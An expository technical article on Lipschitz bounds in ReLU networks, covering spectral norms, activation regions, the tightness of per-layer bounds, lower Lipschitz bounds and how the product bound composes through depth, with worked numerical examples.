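# Lipschitz bounds on feature distances in ReLU networks: how they compose through depth and when they are tight

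## Background: ReLU networks, features and Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz bound on a neural network is a number that limits how far the network's output can move when its input moves a given distance. Every layer has such a bound, including the intermediate ones. The easiest bound to compute is the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. For networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), this product can be exact or far too large.

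### Features and the distance between them

A feedforward network passes a vector through a fixed sequence of layers. Let x be the input, a vector of n_0 real numbers, and set h_0(x) = x. Layer k multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix W_k, adds a bias vector b_k, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) to every entry:

h_k(x) = ReLU(W_k h_(k-1)(x) + b_k), where ReLU(t) = max(0, t).

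One row of W_k and the corresponding entry of b_k make up a neuron. Its pre-activation is the input to the ReLU, so a pre-activation of −3 gives an output of 0 and a pre-activation of 3 gives an output of 3. Training sets the weights and biases, after which they are constant and only x varies.

The feature map h_k of layer k takes the network's input to the output of layer k, after the ReLU. The vector h_k(x) contains the features of x at that layer. Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2021), in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use the term in the same way for hidden layers and have a separate symbol for the map that stops just before the ReLU. Some theorems in the literature are about the map after the ReLU and others about the map before it. Most networks in use end with a layer that has no ReLU, since a score or a prediction may have to be negative.

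For two inputs x and x', the feature distance at layer k is the Euclidean distance between their features, ‖h_k(x) − h_k(x')‖. The Euclidean norm ‖a‖ of a vector a is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The outputs of the layers after layer k depend on x only through h_k(x). If two inputs have nearly equal features at layer k, the later layers produce nearly equal outputs unless they stretch the small difference a great deal. Much of the interest in measuring this comes from robustness. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) connects it with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong.

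An upper bound on feature distance can guarantee that small perturbations won't change a classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier picks one of two classes by the sign of the score w·h_k(x), where w is a vector of length 1, and the score at some input is 2. If features never move more than 4 times as far as the input, a perturbation changes the score by at most 4 times its length, so no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can flip the class. If the best available bound for the same network is 40 instead of 4, the same argument guarantees only a tenth of that distance, 0.05.

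Nguyen and colleagues need upper bounds on Lipschitz constants for a different reason. For many input distributions, including Gaussians, the probability that a real-valued function with Lipschitz constant L deviates from its mean by more than t is at most 2·exp(−ct²/L²), where c is a constant. A smaller L therefore gives a tighter limit on how much features vary across random inputs.

### Lipschitz constants and the spectral norm

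The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ L ‖x − x'‖ for every pair of inputs x and x'.

The function |t| has Lipschitz constant 1, although it has no derivative at 0. The function t² has no Lipschitz constant, because its slope grows without limit. A local Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that works when both inputs must lie in a stated region, such as a small ball. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) defines it for any open set. The local constant never exceeds the global one. When a bound is compared with the "true constant", that term means the Lipschitz constant itself.

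The Lipschitz constant of an affine map f(x) = Wx + b is the spectral norm of W, because the bias cancels in f(x) − f(x') = W(x − x'). The spectral norm is the largest value of ‖Wv‖ over all vectors v of length 1, and it equals the largest singular value of W. A unit vector v that achieves this maximum is a top right singular vector, and the unit vector in the direction of Wv is the matching left singular vector.

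The matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) sends the unit vector (1, 1)/√2 to (3, 9)/√2, which has length √45 ≈ 6.71. It sends the perpendicular unit vector (1, −1)/√2 to (3, −1)/√2, which has length √5 ≈ 2.24. These lengths are the singular values of W, because WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5. So W maps the unit circle to an ellipse with half-axes 6.71 and 2.24. The spectral norm of W, the greatest length it gives any unit vector, is 6.71, and its top singular vectors are (1, 1)/√2 on the input side and (1, 3)/√10 on the output side. Two inputs one unit apart end up 6.71 apart if they differ along (1, 1) and 2.24 apart if they differ along (1, −1).

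Other ways of measuring distance give other matrix norms, and *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) lists the common ones. If the length of a vector is the sum of its absolute entries, the largest stretch is the largest column sum of absolute values, here 7. If the length is the largest absolute entry, the largest stretch is the largest row sum of absolute values, here 9. All distances below are Euclidean, and s_k is the spectral norm of W_k.

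### Activation patterns and affine pieces

A ReLU does one of two simple things to a number: it passes the number on or replaces it with 0. The activation pattern of an input is the record of which neurons do which. A neuron is active if its pre-activation is strictly positive and inactive otherwise, a convention that Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, also adopt. Write the record for layer k as a diagonal matrix D_k, with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. Applying the ReLU to the pre-activations is then the same as multiplying them by D_k, so that

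h_k(x) = D_k (W_k h_(k-1)(x) + b_k).

Substituting the formula for h_(k-1), then the one for h_(k-2), and so on down to the input gives h_k(x) = Jx + c for all inputs that share the pattern up to layer k, where

J = D_k W_k D_(k-1) W_(k-1) ... D_1 W_1

and the constant vector c collects the biases. The matrix J is the Jacobian of h_k, the table of partial derivatives of the features with respect to the entries of the input. The biases drop out of J, although they still determine where one pattern gives way to another.

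The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region with flat sides. In the first layer, each pre-activation is an affine function of x, so its sign divides the input space along a hyperplane. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, each pre-activation in the second layer is also affine in x, and its sign can divide the region again. The same holds at every later layer, so each region is the solution set of one linear inequality per neuron, as *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) shows. A deeper neuron's boundary is flat inside each region cut out by the earlier layers, but it can bend between regions. The network is continuous and is affine on each of these finitely many regions, so it is called piecewise affine.

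*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) works through an example small enough that all its activation patterns can be listed. The network has two inputs, p and q, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. The rows of W_1 are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the rows of W_2 are (−1, 1, −1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Seven activation patterns occur. Two occur only on the half-lines where q = 0, which have no area. The other five cover the rest of the plane, and the norms in the last column follow from their Jacobians.

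| Inputs | Pattern, layer 1 | Pattern, layer 2 | h_2(p, q) | Spectral norm of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p > 0, q > p | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | (q − p, q, 0) | 1.618 |
| p > 0, 0 < q < p | 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 | (0, q, 0) | 1 |
| p > 0, q < 0 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 | (0, 0, −q) | 1 |
| p < 0, q < 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | (0, 0, −q) | 1 |
| p < 0, q > 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 | (q, q, 0) | 1.414 |

The two regions with q < 0 have different patterns but the same formula for h_2, so an activation region can be smaller than the largest region on which the map is affine. Partly for this reason, "linear region" has no settled meaning. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in use. With an output layer added, this network has from three to seven linear regions, depending on the definition.

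### The true constant of a feature map

The true Lipschitz constant of h_k is the largest spectral norm of J over the activation patterns whose input regions contain a small ball.

The constant is at most the largest spectral norm ‖J‖ among the Jacobians J of the regions. The straight segment from x to x' passes through finitely many regions and, because they are convex, crosses each at most once. Within a region with Jacobian J, the features move at most ‖J‖ times as far as the input, so adding up the pieces bounds the feature distance by the largest ‖J‖ times the length of the segment. This also holds for a segment that runs along a boundary, since h_k is continuous and the formula of a neighbouring open region holds on the boundary too. The constant is also at least the largest ‖J‖, because a short step from an interior point of the region with that norm, along the top right singular vector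 of J, moves the features exactly ‖J‖ times as far as the input. The same argument gives the local constant on a ball or any other convex open set, using only the patterns that occur on open pieces of that set.

Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, proves the result for every network whose layers are continuous and piecewise linear, a class that includes ReLU networks. Nguyen and colleagues prove a version for the map that stops before the last ReLU, in networks with random weights and no biases.

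The largest norm in the table, 1.618, is the true Lipschitz constant of h_2. The inputs (1, 5) and (2, 3.382), both in the region p > 0, q > p, are 1.902 apart. Their features, (4, 5, 0) and (1.382, 3.382, 0), are 3.078 apart, which gives a ratio of 1.618. The inputs (2, 1) and (9, 1) are 7 apart, but both have the features (0, 1, 0). A Lipschitz constant describes the worst pair of inputs, and the ratio for a typical pair may be much smaller.

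### Why kinks do no harm

The restriction to open regions leaves out the kinks, the boundary points where the pattern changes and h_k may have no derivative. Jordan and Dimakis handle these points with the generalized Jacobian, which at a kink consists of the limits of the Jacobians at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of those limits. A weighted average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest among them. So, as Bhowmick and colleagues point out, some neighbouring region has a Jacobian with a norm at least as large as any at the kink, and leaving out the kinks doesn't change the maximum norm.

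Including points where a ReLU's input is 0 can give a wrong answer if the chain rule is used to compute the Jacobian, as in training software. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2t − ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), whose slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at t = 0. Setting that derivative to 1 instead gives a slope of 0.

The same thing can happen with the matrix product above. Consider a network with a single input t whose first layer has pre-activations 2t + 2, t and −t, and whose second layer takes the first output, minus the second, plus the third, minus 1. The result is |t + 1|, whose true Lipschitz constant is 1. At t = 0 only the first of the three neurons is active. That pattern occurs at no other input, and for it the product D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 equals 2. The maximum over all patterns is therefore 2, while the maximum over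 patterns on open regions is 1. This happens because the second and third neurons switch at exactly the same point. If their biases are shifted slightly, so that both are off between −0.01 and 0.01, the slope there is 2 and so is the true constant. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, among all choices of weights and biases, the networks with such coincidences form a set of measure zero.

### The question

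The formula for the true constant is exact but impractical to compute. The number of activation patterns can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and Splittgerber cites a 2018 proof by Virmaux and Scaman that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks and Euclidean distance. Splittgerber's program skips groups of regions that cannot contain the maximum, but it still took about eleven hours on a ReLU network with 44 hidden neurons and had not finished after twelve hours on one with 48.

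Spectral norms, by contrast, take a fraction of a second to compute. For the network in the table, s_1 is 1.414 and s_2 is 1.932, and their product, 2.732, is a valid upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant of 1.618. How good a bound on feature distance do the layer norms give in general? And does "tight" mean that the bound equals the true constant of a given network, or that no smaller upper bound can be computed from the norms alone?

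## One layer: how far it can stretch or shrink a distance

The affine part of a ReLU layer stretches the distance between two inputs by at most the spectral norm s of its weight matrix, and the ReLU never lengthens a distance. The feature distance after one layer is therefore at most s times the distance before it. The biases often determine whether a layer can reach this limit, even though they don't affect s.

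### The affine map

Let x and x' be two inputs to a layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b, and let d = x − x'. The bias cancels, so the two pre-activation vectors differ by Wd. The singular value decomposition of W shows how long Wd can be. It provides perpendicular unit vectors v_1, ..., v_n that span the input space, and W sends each v_i to σ_i u_i. Here σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ ... ≥ σ_n ≥ 0 are the singular values, and the vectors u_i with σ_i > 0 are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. If d = c_1 v_1 + ... + c_n v_n, then Pythagoras' theorem gives

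‖Wd‖² = σ_1² c_1² + ... + σ_n² c_n² ≤ σ_1² (c_1² + ... + c_n²) = s² ‖d‖².

The two sides are equal when d is a multiple of v_1, the top right singular vector. So for every input x and nonzero t, the affine map stretches the distance between x and x + t v_1 by exactly s. For a difference in another direction, the map multiplies the squared length by a weighted average of the squared singular values. For example, the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has squared singular values 45 and 5. The difference (1, 0) lies halfway between the two right singular vectors, so the weights are equal and its squared length becomes (45 + 5)/2 = 25. This matches the direct calculation, since W sends (1, 0) to (3, 4).

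The bias cancels only in exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a handwritten-digit classifier, then set the output layer's bias to cancel it. The Lipschitz bounds did not change, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the huge intermediate values caused large rounding errors in the outputs. For each of 24 test images that the exact-arithmetic bounds certified as robust, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network put in a different class.

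### Computing the spectral norm

For a dense layer the standard method is power iteration. It starts from a random unit vector v and repeats two steps:

u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖, then v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖.

The current estimate of s is ‖Wv‖. Each round multiplies the component of v along v_i by σ_i² and then rescales v, so the other components shrink relative to the one along v_1. In the 2-by-2 example, the ratio of the squared singular values is 5/45, so the component along v_2 shrinks ninefold per round relative to the one along v_1. Starting from v = (1, 0), the first three estimates are 5, 6.672 and 6.7077, and the true value is √45 ≈ 6.7082. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close.

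The weights change little from one training step to the next, so software can update the previous u and v instead of starting again. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) does this for products of weight matrices in language models, where a single product can have 67 million entries, and finds that one round per forward pass is enough in steady training. If the true norm suddenly grows by a factor ρ, the old vectors underestimate it by at most that factor until the next update.

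Power iteration measures how far W stretches one particular unit vector, so in exact arithmetic it never overestimates s. A robustness guarantee needs a value that is never too low, and two simple formulas provide one. The first is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the sum of all the σ_i². The second is the square root of the product of the largest absolute column sum and the largest absolute row sum. For the example they give 7.07 and 7.94. They are much looser on larger matrices, where Murray found that they overestimated the norms of hidden layers by a factor of 4 to 16.

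Gram iteration gives a tighter upper bound than the Frobenius norm. It replaces W by WᵀW, whose singular values are the squares of those of W, and repeats this on the result. After n rounds it takes the Frobenius norm and then the 2ⁿ-th root. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the Frobenius norm, so the bound quickly approaches that value. In the example, the bounds after zero, one and two rounds are 7.07, 6.729 and 6.7083. Two rounds of each method place s between 6.7077 and 6.7083.

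Rounding could still push a computed upper bound below the true norm. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) rules this out with an implementation in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in proof checker verifies that the returned number is an upper bound. Murray reports that Gram iteration in exact fractions takes tens of hours for a layer with 3,072 inputs and 512 neurons. A version in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic that tracks rounding error took 19.5 seconds for the whole network containing that layer, and the two results agreed to about ten significant digits.

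A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across a signal or an image. This is a linear operation, so it has a matrix, and s is the spectral norm of that matrix. The norm depends on how the layer handles the ends of the signal. For example, suppose the kernel is (1, 1, 1) and the signal has four numbers. If the signal wraps around at its ends (circular padding), each output is the sum of three neighbours, the constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (3, 3, 3, 3), and the norm is 3. If the signal has zeros beyond its ends instead (zero padding), the norm is about 2.618, and it approaches 3 as the signal gets longer.

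For images, a convolution's matrix is too large to write down. With 64 channels in and out and 32-by-32 images, it has 65,536 rows and columns, though a 3-by-3 kernel contains only 36,864 weights. Power iteration still works, because the convolution computes Wv and the transposed convolution computes Wᵀu, but each round takes more computation for larger images. For circular padding, a Fourier transform splits the matrix into one small matrix per frequency, and the largest of their norms is exactly s. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), which surveys these methods, notes that using the circular formula for other kinds of padding can introduce a large error.

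Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, found an upper bound that doesn't depend on the image size. They treat the kernel as a four-dimensional array and compute its tensor norm, which extends the spectral norm to arrays with more than two axes. For a kernel of height h and width w, the layer's spectral norm is at least the tensor norm and at most √(hw) times it. The upper bound is at most 3 times the true spectral norm for a 3-by-3 kernel, and it is exact for a 1-by-1 kernel.

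Their proof also shows a flaw in an older shortcut, which reshapes the kernel into a matrix with one row or column per output channel and uses the norm of that matrix. The reshaped matrix is only a piece of the layer's full matrix, so its norm can be too small. For the kernel (1, 1, 1), the norm is √3 ≈ 1.73, but the circular layer stretches some signals by a factor of 3.

### The ReLU

Take two numbers a and b, and compare ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) with a − b. If both numbers are non-negative, the two differences are the same. If both are negative, the difference after the ReLU is 0. If a ≥ 0 and b < 0, the difference after the ReLU is a, which is smaller than a − b. So the ReLU never enlarges a difference between two numbers and never reverses its sign. Squaring and adding over the coordinates of two vectors y and y' gives

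‖ReLU(y) − ReLU(y')‖ ≤ ‖y − y'‖.

A map with this property is nonexpansive. With the bound for the affine map, it yields the layer-wise bound:

‖ReLU(Wx + b) − ReLU(Wx' + b)‖ ≤ s ‖x − x'‖.

By the three cases, the ReLU preserves the distance between y and y' exactly when every coordinate in which they differ is non-negative in both. No coordinate can make up for a loss in another, so each must keep its full difference. The vectors (2, −1) and (5, −1) remain 3 apart because their negative coordinates are equal. The vectors (2, −1) and (5, −2) start √10 ≈ 3.16 apart and end 3 apart.

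A stronger inequality also holds. Let d = y − y' be the change in the input to the ReLU and r = ReLU(y) − ReLU(y') the change in its output. By the three cases, each r_i lies between 0 and d_i, so r_i² ≤ r_i d_i. Summing over the coordinates gives

‖r‖² ≤ r · d.

Since r · d ≤ ‖r‖ ‖d‖, the inequality ‖r‖² ≤ r · d implies ‖r‖ ≤ ‖d‖. The converse is false. The absolute value is also nonexpansive, but when its input moves from 0 to −1, the input change is d = −1 and the output change is r = 1, so ‖r‖² = 1 while r · d = −1.

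Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, trace the difference to the equation ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2. The ReLU is therefore the average of the identity map and the absolute value, which is nonexpansive, and such averages are called firmly nonexpansive. If the input changes by d and the output by r, then r = (d + q)/2, where q is the change in the absolute values and has length at most ‖d‖. Putting q = 2r − d into ‖q‖² ≤ ‖d‖² and cancelling gives ‖r‖² ≤ r · d again.

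Geometrically, r must lie in the ball that has the segment from 0 to d as a diameter. The nonexpansive property alone would allow r anywhere in the larger ball of radius ‖d‖ around 0, including at −d. For example, if y = (2, −1) and y' = (1, 3), the changes are d = (1, −4) and r = (1, −3), so ‖r‖² = 10, r · d = 13 and ‖d‖² = 17. This stronger constraint doesn't improve the norm bound for a single layer, but several sharper bounds for networks with more than one layer rely on it.

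### When the layer-wise bound is exact

A pair of inputs reaches the bound only if the affine map stretches their difference by the full factor s and the ReLU then preserves the stretched difference. A step along the top right singular vector v_1 changes the pre-activations in proportion to the top left singular vector u_1, so it affects only the neurons where u_1 has a nonzero entry. If some input makes all of these neurons active, a short enough step along v_1 keeps them active. The ReLU then leaves the change unaltered, and the features move exactly s times as far as the input.

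This condition is also necessary, except that when several singular values tie for the largest, it need only hold for some choice of u_1. The layer's true constant is the largest spectral norm of DW over the activation patterns D that occur on open regions. If it equals s, then ‖DWv‖ = s for one of these patterns D and some unit vector v. Since ‖Wv‖ is at most s, v must be a top right singular vector of W, and Wv must be zero at every inactive neuron.

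The bound is exact whenever some input activates every neuron. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* to prove that the bound is exact for a layer whose weight matrix W is square and invertible, as almost all square matrices are. If W is invertible, the equation Wx + b = (1, ..., 1) has a solution, and at that x every pre-activation is 1. The same argument covers a layer with fewer neurons than inputs if the rows of W are linearly independent. Kuang and colleagues also show that when the ReLU comes before the matrix, the bound is exact even if W has no inverse, because any input with all entries positive activates every ReLU.

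With more neurons than inputs the bound can fail to be exact. The smallest example has one input and two neurons:

x ↦ (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)).

The layer x ↦ (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) has Lipschitz constant 1, although its weight matrix, the column (1, −1), has spectral norm √2 ≈ 1.414. The top left singular vector is (1, −1)/√2, so stretching a distance by √2 would require both neurons to be active at the same input, and they never are. The features are (x, 0) for x > 0 and (0, −x) for x < 0, so two inputs on the same side of 0 are exactly as far apart as their features. Two inputs x and x' on opposite sides of 0 have features √(x² + x'²) apart, which is less than the distance between the inputs, |x| + |x'|.

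*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) lists the spectral norm as the exact global Lipschitz constant of an affine map followed by a ReLU. The example shows that it is only an upper bound in general. The paper's own version of the largest-Jacobian-norm rule gives the correct value of 1 for this example.

Adding a bias of 1 to both neurons changes the features to (ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(1 − x)), so both neurons are active for every x between −1 and 1. The inputs −0.5 and 0.5 are 1 apart, and their features, (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), are 1.414 apart. The bound is now exact, although the weight matrix and its norm are the same as before. Any formula that uses only the weight matrix therefore gives the same result for both layers.

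A single layer cannot fall far short of its norm, however, if its input can be any vector. Pick a direction e for which no neuron with nonzero weights has a pre-activation change of zero. Far enough out along e the biases no longer affect any sign, so each of these neurons is active either far out along e or far out along −e, but not both. Let D and D' be the two activation patterns. They divide the neurons between them, so

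s² = ‖Wv_1‖² = ‖DWv_1‖² + ‖D'Wv_1‖².

One of the two terms is at least s²/2, so the true constant of any single ReLU layer is between s/√2 and s, whatever its width and biases. The two-neuron example with zero bias attains the lower bound. The proof of this bound uses inputs in both directions, e and −e, so the bound isn't guaranteed for later layers, which receive only non-negative features.

### How far a layer can shrink a distance

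An upper Lipschitz bound limits how far apart two inputs can end up, but sets no limit on how close. The scalar ReLU sends both −1 and −50 to 0. Two inputs with nearly the same features may thus be far apart, and a small feature distance is no evidence that the inputs were similar. A guarantee in that direction needs a lower Lipschitz bound, a number κ > 0 such that

‖ReLU(Wx + b) − ReLU(Wx' + b)‖ ≥ κ ‖x − x'‖ for every pair of inputs.

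For an affine map, the best κ is the smallest singular value σ_n, by the same expansion that gave the upper bound. Adding a ReLU can reduce κ. For example, the layer x ↦ (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) maps the inputs −1 and 1, which are 2 apart, to (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are about 1.414 apart. Without the ReLU, they would be about 2.828 apart.

A layer can have a positive κ only if it is injective, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same features. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) characterises injectivity for layers without biases, and *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (Freeman and Haider, 2025) states the version with biases. The layer is injective exactly when, at every input x, the weight rows of the neurons with non-negative pre-activation span the input space. To see why the condition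 is necessary, suppose these rows fail to span at some x. Then some direction z is perpendicular to all of them. A small enough step from x along z leaves their pre-activations unchanged and keeps the others negative, so the new point has the same features as x.

The condition requires a wide layer. The neurons active far out along e are different from those active far out along −e, and each group needs at least n neurons to span an n-dimensional space. Puthawala and colleagues prove that an injective layer therefore needs at least 2n neurons. They also show how to build one with exactly 2n, by taking n linearly independent rows and adding a negative multiple of each. Random weights need more neurons. With independent Gaussian weights and a large number of inputs, the layer is almost surely injective if it has 10.5 or more neurons per input, and almost surely not injective if it has 3.3 or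 fewer. A square layer is never injective, so a generic square layer has an exact upper bound but no positive lower bound.

For a layer with biases, Puthawala and colleagues propose discarding every neuron with a negative bias and testing the rest as if they had no bias. Every layer that passes is injective, but some injective layers fail. For example, the layer with neurons ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(2 − x) is injective because at least one of them has a non-negative pre-activation at every x. It fails because the test discards ReLU(x − 1), and ReLU(2 − x) cannot pass alone.

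How large κ can be depends on the worst set of active neurons. At each input, take the rows with non-negative pre-activation and find the smallest singular value of the matrix they form. Let a be the least value this takes over all inputs. Freeman and Haider prove that the best lower bound of an injective layer satisfies

a/2 ≤ κ ≤ a.

The upper limit comes from an open region where the worst set of neurons is active, since the layer is affine there and scales distances along some direction by exactly a. The lower limit uses only the neurons whose pre-activation is non-negative at the midpoint of x and x'. Each of these neurons also has a non-negative pre-activation at x, at x' or at both. If it does at both, its output changes by as much as its pre-activation. If it does only at x, let its pre-activations be p ≥ 0 at x and q < 0 at x'. The midpoint value (p + q)/2 is non-negative, so p ≥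 −q, and the output change p is at least half of p − q. The output of every neuron in the midpoint set therefore changes by at least half as much as its pre-activation, and the weight matrix restricted to these neurons has a smallest singular value of at least a.

Puthawala and colleagues proved a bound of a/√(2m) for a layer with m neurons. Their proof follows the segment from x to x', which can cross up to m changes of activation, so the bound weakens as the layer gets wider. With 512 neurons, their bound is a/32, while the midpoint argument gives a/2.

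Three choices of bias for the two-neuron layer show how independently the upper and lower constants can vary. All three layers have the same weight matrix, with spectral norm 1.414.

| Bias of both neurons | Lipschitz constant | a | Best lower bound κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.707 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With bias −1, every input between −1 and 1 has the features (0, 0). With bias 1, no pair has a ratio of exactly 0.707, but the ratio for the inputs −t and t approaches 0.707 as t grows. *The Optimal Condition Number for ReLU Function* (2025) measures a layer's stability by dividing its upper constant by its lower one, and the ideal value is 1. The value is 1.414 for bias 0 and 2 for bias 1, so the layer with bias 1, whose norm bound is exact, is less stable.

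In the rows with bias 1 and 0, κ is a/√2. Freeman and Haider show that κ also has this value in any number of dimensions when a bias-free layer contains the negative of each of its weight rows. The best universal constant is therefore between 1/2 and 1/√2. Its exact value is an open problem, though they cite numerical experiments as strong evidence that it is 1/2.

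## Composition through depth: the product bound on feature distances

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies the distance between two feature vectors by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so these factors multiply. For every layer k and every pair of inputs x and x',

‖h_k(x) − h_k(x')‖ ≤ s_k s_(k-1) ... s_1 ‖x − x'‖.

This is the product bound. It needs one number per layer and holds for all inputs at once.

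### The derivation

The proof is an induction on k. For k = 1 the statement is the layer-wise bound, because h_0(x) = x. Suppose it holds at layer k − 1. Layer k receives the vectors h_(k-1)(x) and h_(k-1)(x'), so the layer-wise bound gives

‖h_k(x) − h_k(x')‖ ≤ s_k ‖h_(k-1)(x) − h_(k-1)(x')‖.

Replacing the distance on the right by its own bound, s_(k-1) ... s_1 ‖x − x'‖, gives the statement at layer k.

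The induction can start at any earlier layer j instead of at the input, which gives

‖h_k(x) − h_k(x')‖ ≤ s_k s_(k-1) ... s_(j+1) ‖h_j(x) − h_j(x')‖.

This version helps when the features at layer j are already computed. The measured distance between them is at most s_j ... s_1 ‖x − x'‖, so a bound that starts from this distance is at least as tight as one that starts from the input.

This proof uses only one property of the ReLU, that it never increases the distance between two points. Layers may differ in width, and the weight matrices may lack full rank. The same inequality holds for an output layer without a ReLU.

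Mohammadigohari and Mücke (2026), in *Brownian Heads for Deep ReLU Representations*, rely on this generality. They study how easily a predictor attached to the last hidden layer can fit random labels, and they pair the bound on distances with one on the length of a single feature vector:

‖h_k(x)‖ ≤ s_k ... s_1 ‖x‖ + (s_k ... s_2) ‖b_1‖ + ... + s_k ‖b_(k-1)‖ + ‖b_k‖.

Each bias appears in this bound on the length of a feature vector, multiplied by the norms of the layers after it, because biases cancel only in the bound on the distance between two feature vectors.

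### Where the bound comes from

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013), the paper that introduced adversarial examples, applied this argument to neural networks. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) write that, to their knowledge, this was the first upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. Szegedy et al. computed a norm for each weight layer of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The running product in the last row is calculated from these eight norms.

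| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 2.75 | 10 | 7 | 7.5 | 11 | 3.12 | 4 | 4 |
| Running product | 2.75 | 27.5 | 193 | 1,444 | 15,881 | 49,550 | 198,198 | 792,792 |

No layer stretches a distance by more than a factor of 11, yet the bound for all eight layers together is about 793,000. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that a small bound rules out adversarial examples close to an input, but a large one doesn't show that any exist.

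The value differs between trained copies of the network. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the calculation on trained weights from the MatConvNet toolbox and obtained 2,510 for AlexNet and 9.67 × 10¹² for GoogLeNet, a deeper network with parallel branches.

### Two networks with the same bound

Network A has weight matrices W_1 = diag(2, 1) and W_2 = diag(3, 1), where diag(a, b) multiplies the first coordinate by a and the second by b. Network B has the same W_1 but W_2 = diag(1, 3). All biases are zero. In both networks s_1 = 2 and s_2 = 3, so the product bound at layer 2 is 6 times the input distance.

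The inputs (1, 1) and (1.1, 1) are 0.1 apart. The first layer maps them to (2, 1) and (2.2, 1), doubling their distance to 0.2. The second layer of A triples the first coordinate, so the features become (6, 1) and (6.6, 1), which are 0.6 apart. The second layer of B triples the second coordinate instead, so the features become (2, 3) and (2.2, 3), which are still 0.2 apart. The product bound is 0.6 for both networks.

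A pair that differs in the second coordinate reverses the order of the two networks:

| Distance | (1, 1) and (1.1, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, both networks | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Layer 2, network A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Layer 2, network B | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Product bound from the input | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bound from the measured layer-1 distance | 0.6 | 0.3 |

For inputs with positive entries, A computes (6p, q) and B computes (2p, 3q). Neither network stretches distances more on other inputs, so the true constants of h_2 are 6 for A and 3 for B. The tightness ratio (the true constant divided by the product bound) is 1 for A and 0.5 for B.

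Each layer of B has a true Lipschitz constant equal to its spectral norm. The product bound is loose only because the direction that layer 1 stretches most is not the one that layer 2 stretches most. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) make the general point in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that the product of two functions' best possible constants need not be the best possible constant of their composition.

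### Skip connections and other graphs

The induction works for any sequence of maps with known Lipschitz constants, so other kinds of layer only need a constant of their own. Many networks contain residual blocks, which add a block's input to the output of a branch φ, so that the block computes x + φ(x). If φ has Lipschitz constant c, the triangle inequality gives

‖x + φ(x) − x' − φ(x')‖ ≤ ‖x − x'‖ + ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x − x'‖.

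If the branch φ of a residual block x + φ(x) has Lipschitz constant c, the block contributes a factor of 1 + c to the product bound. For scalar input and φ(x) = ReLU(x), the block has slope 2 for positive x, so the rule is exact. For φ(x) = −ReLU(x), the block computes min(x, 0), which has Lipschitz constant 1, but the rule still gives 2. The rule depends on the branch only through c, so it gives the same bound whether the branch reinforces the input or cancels it.

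The factor 1 + c is greater than 1 whenever c > 0, so the bound grows with depth even when c is small. Fifty residual blocks whose branches each have Lipschitz constant 0.1 give a bound of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

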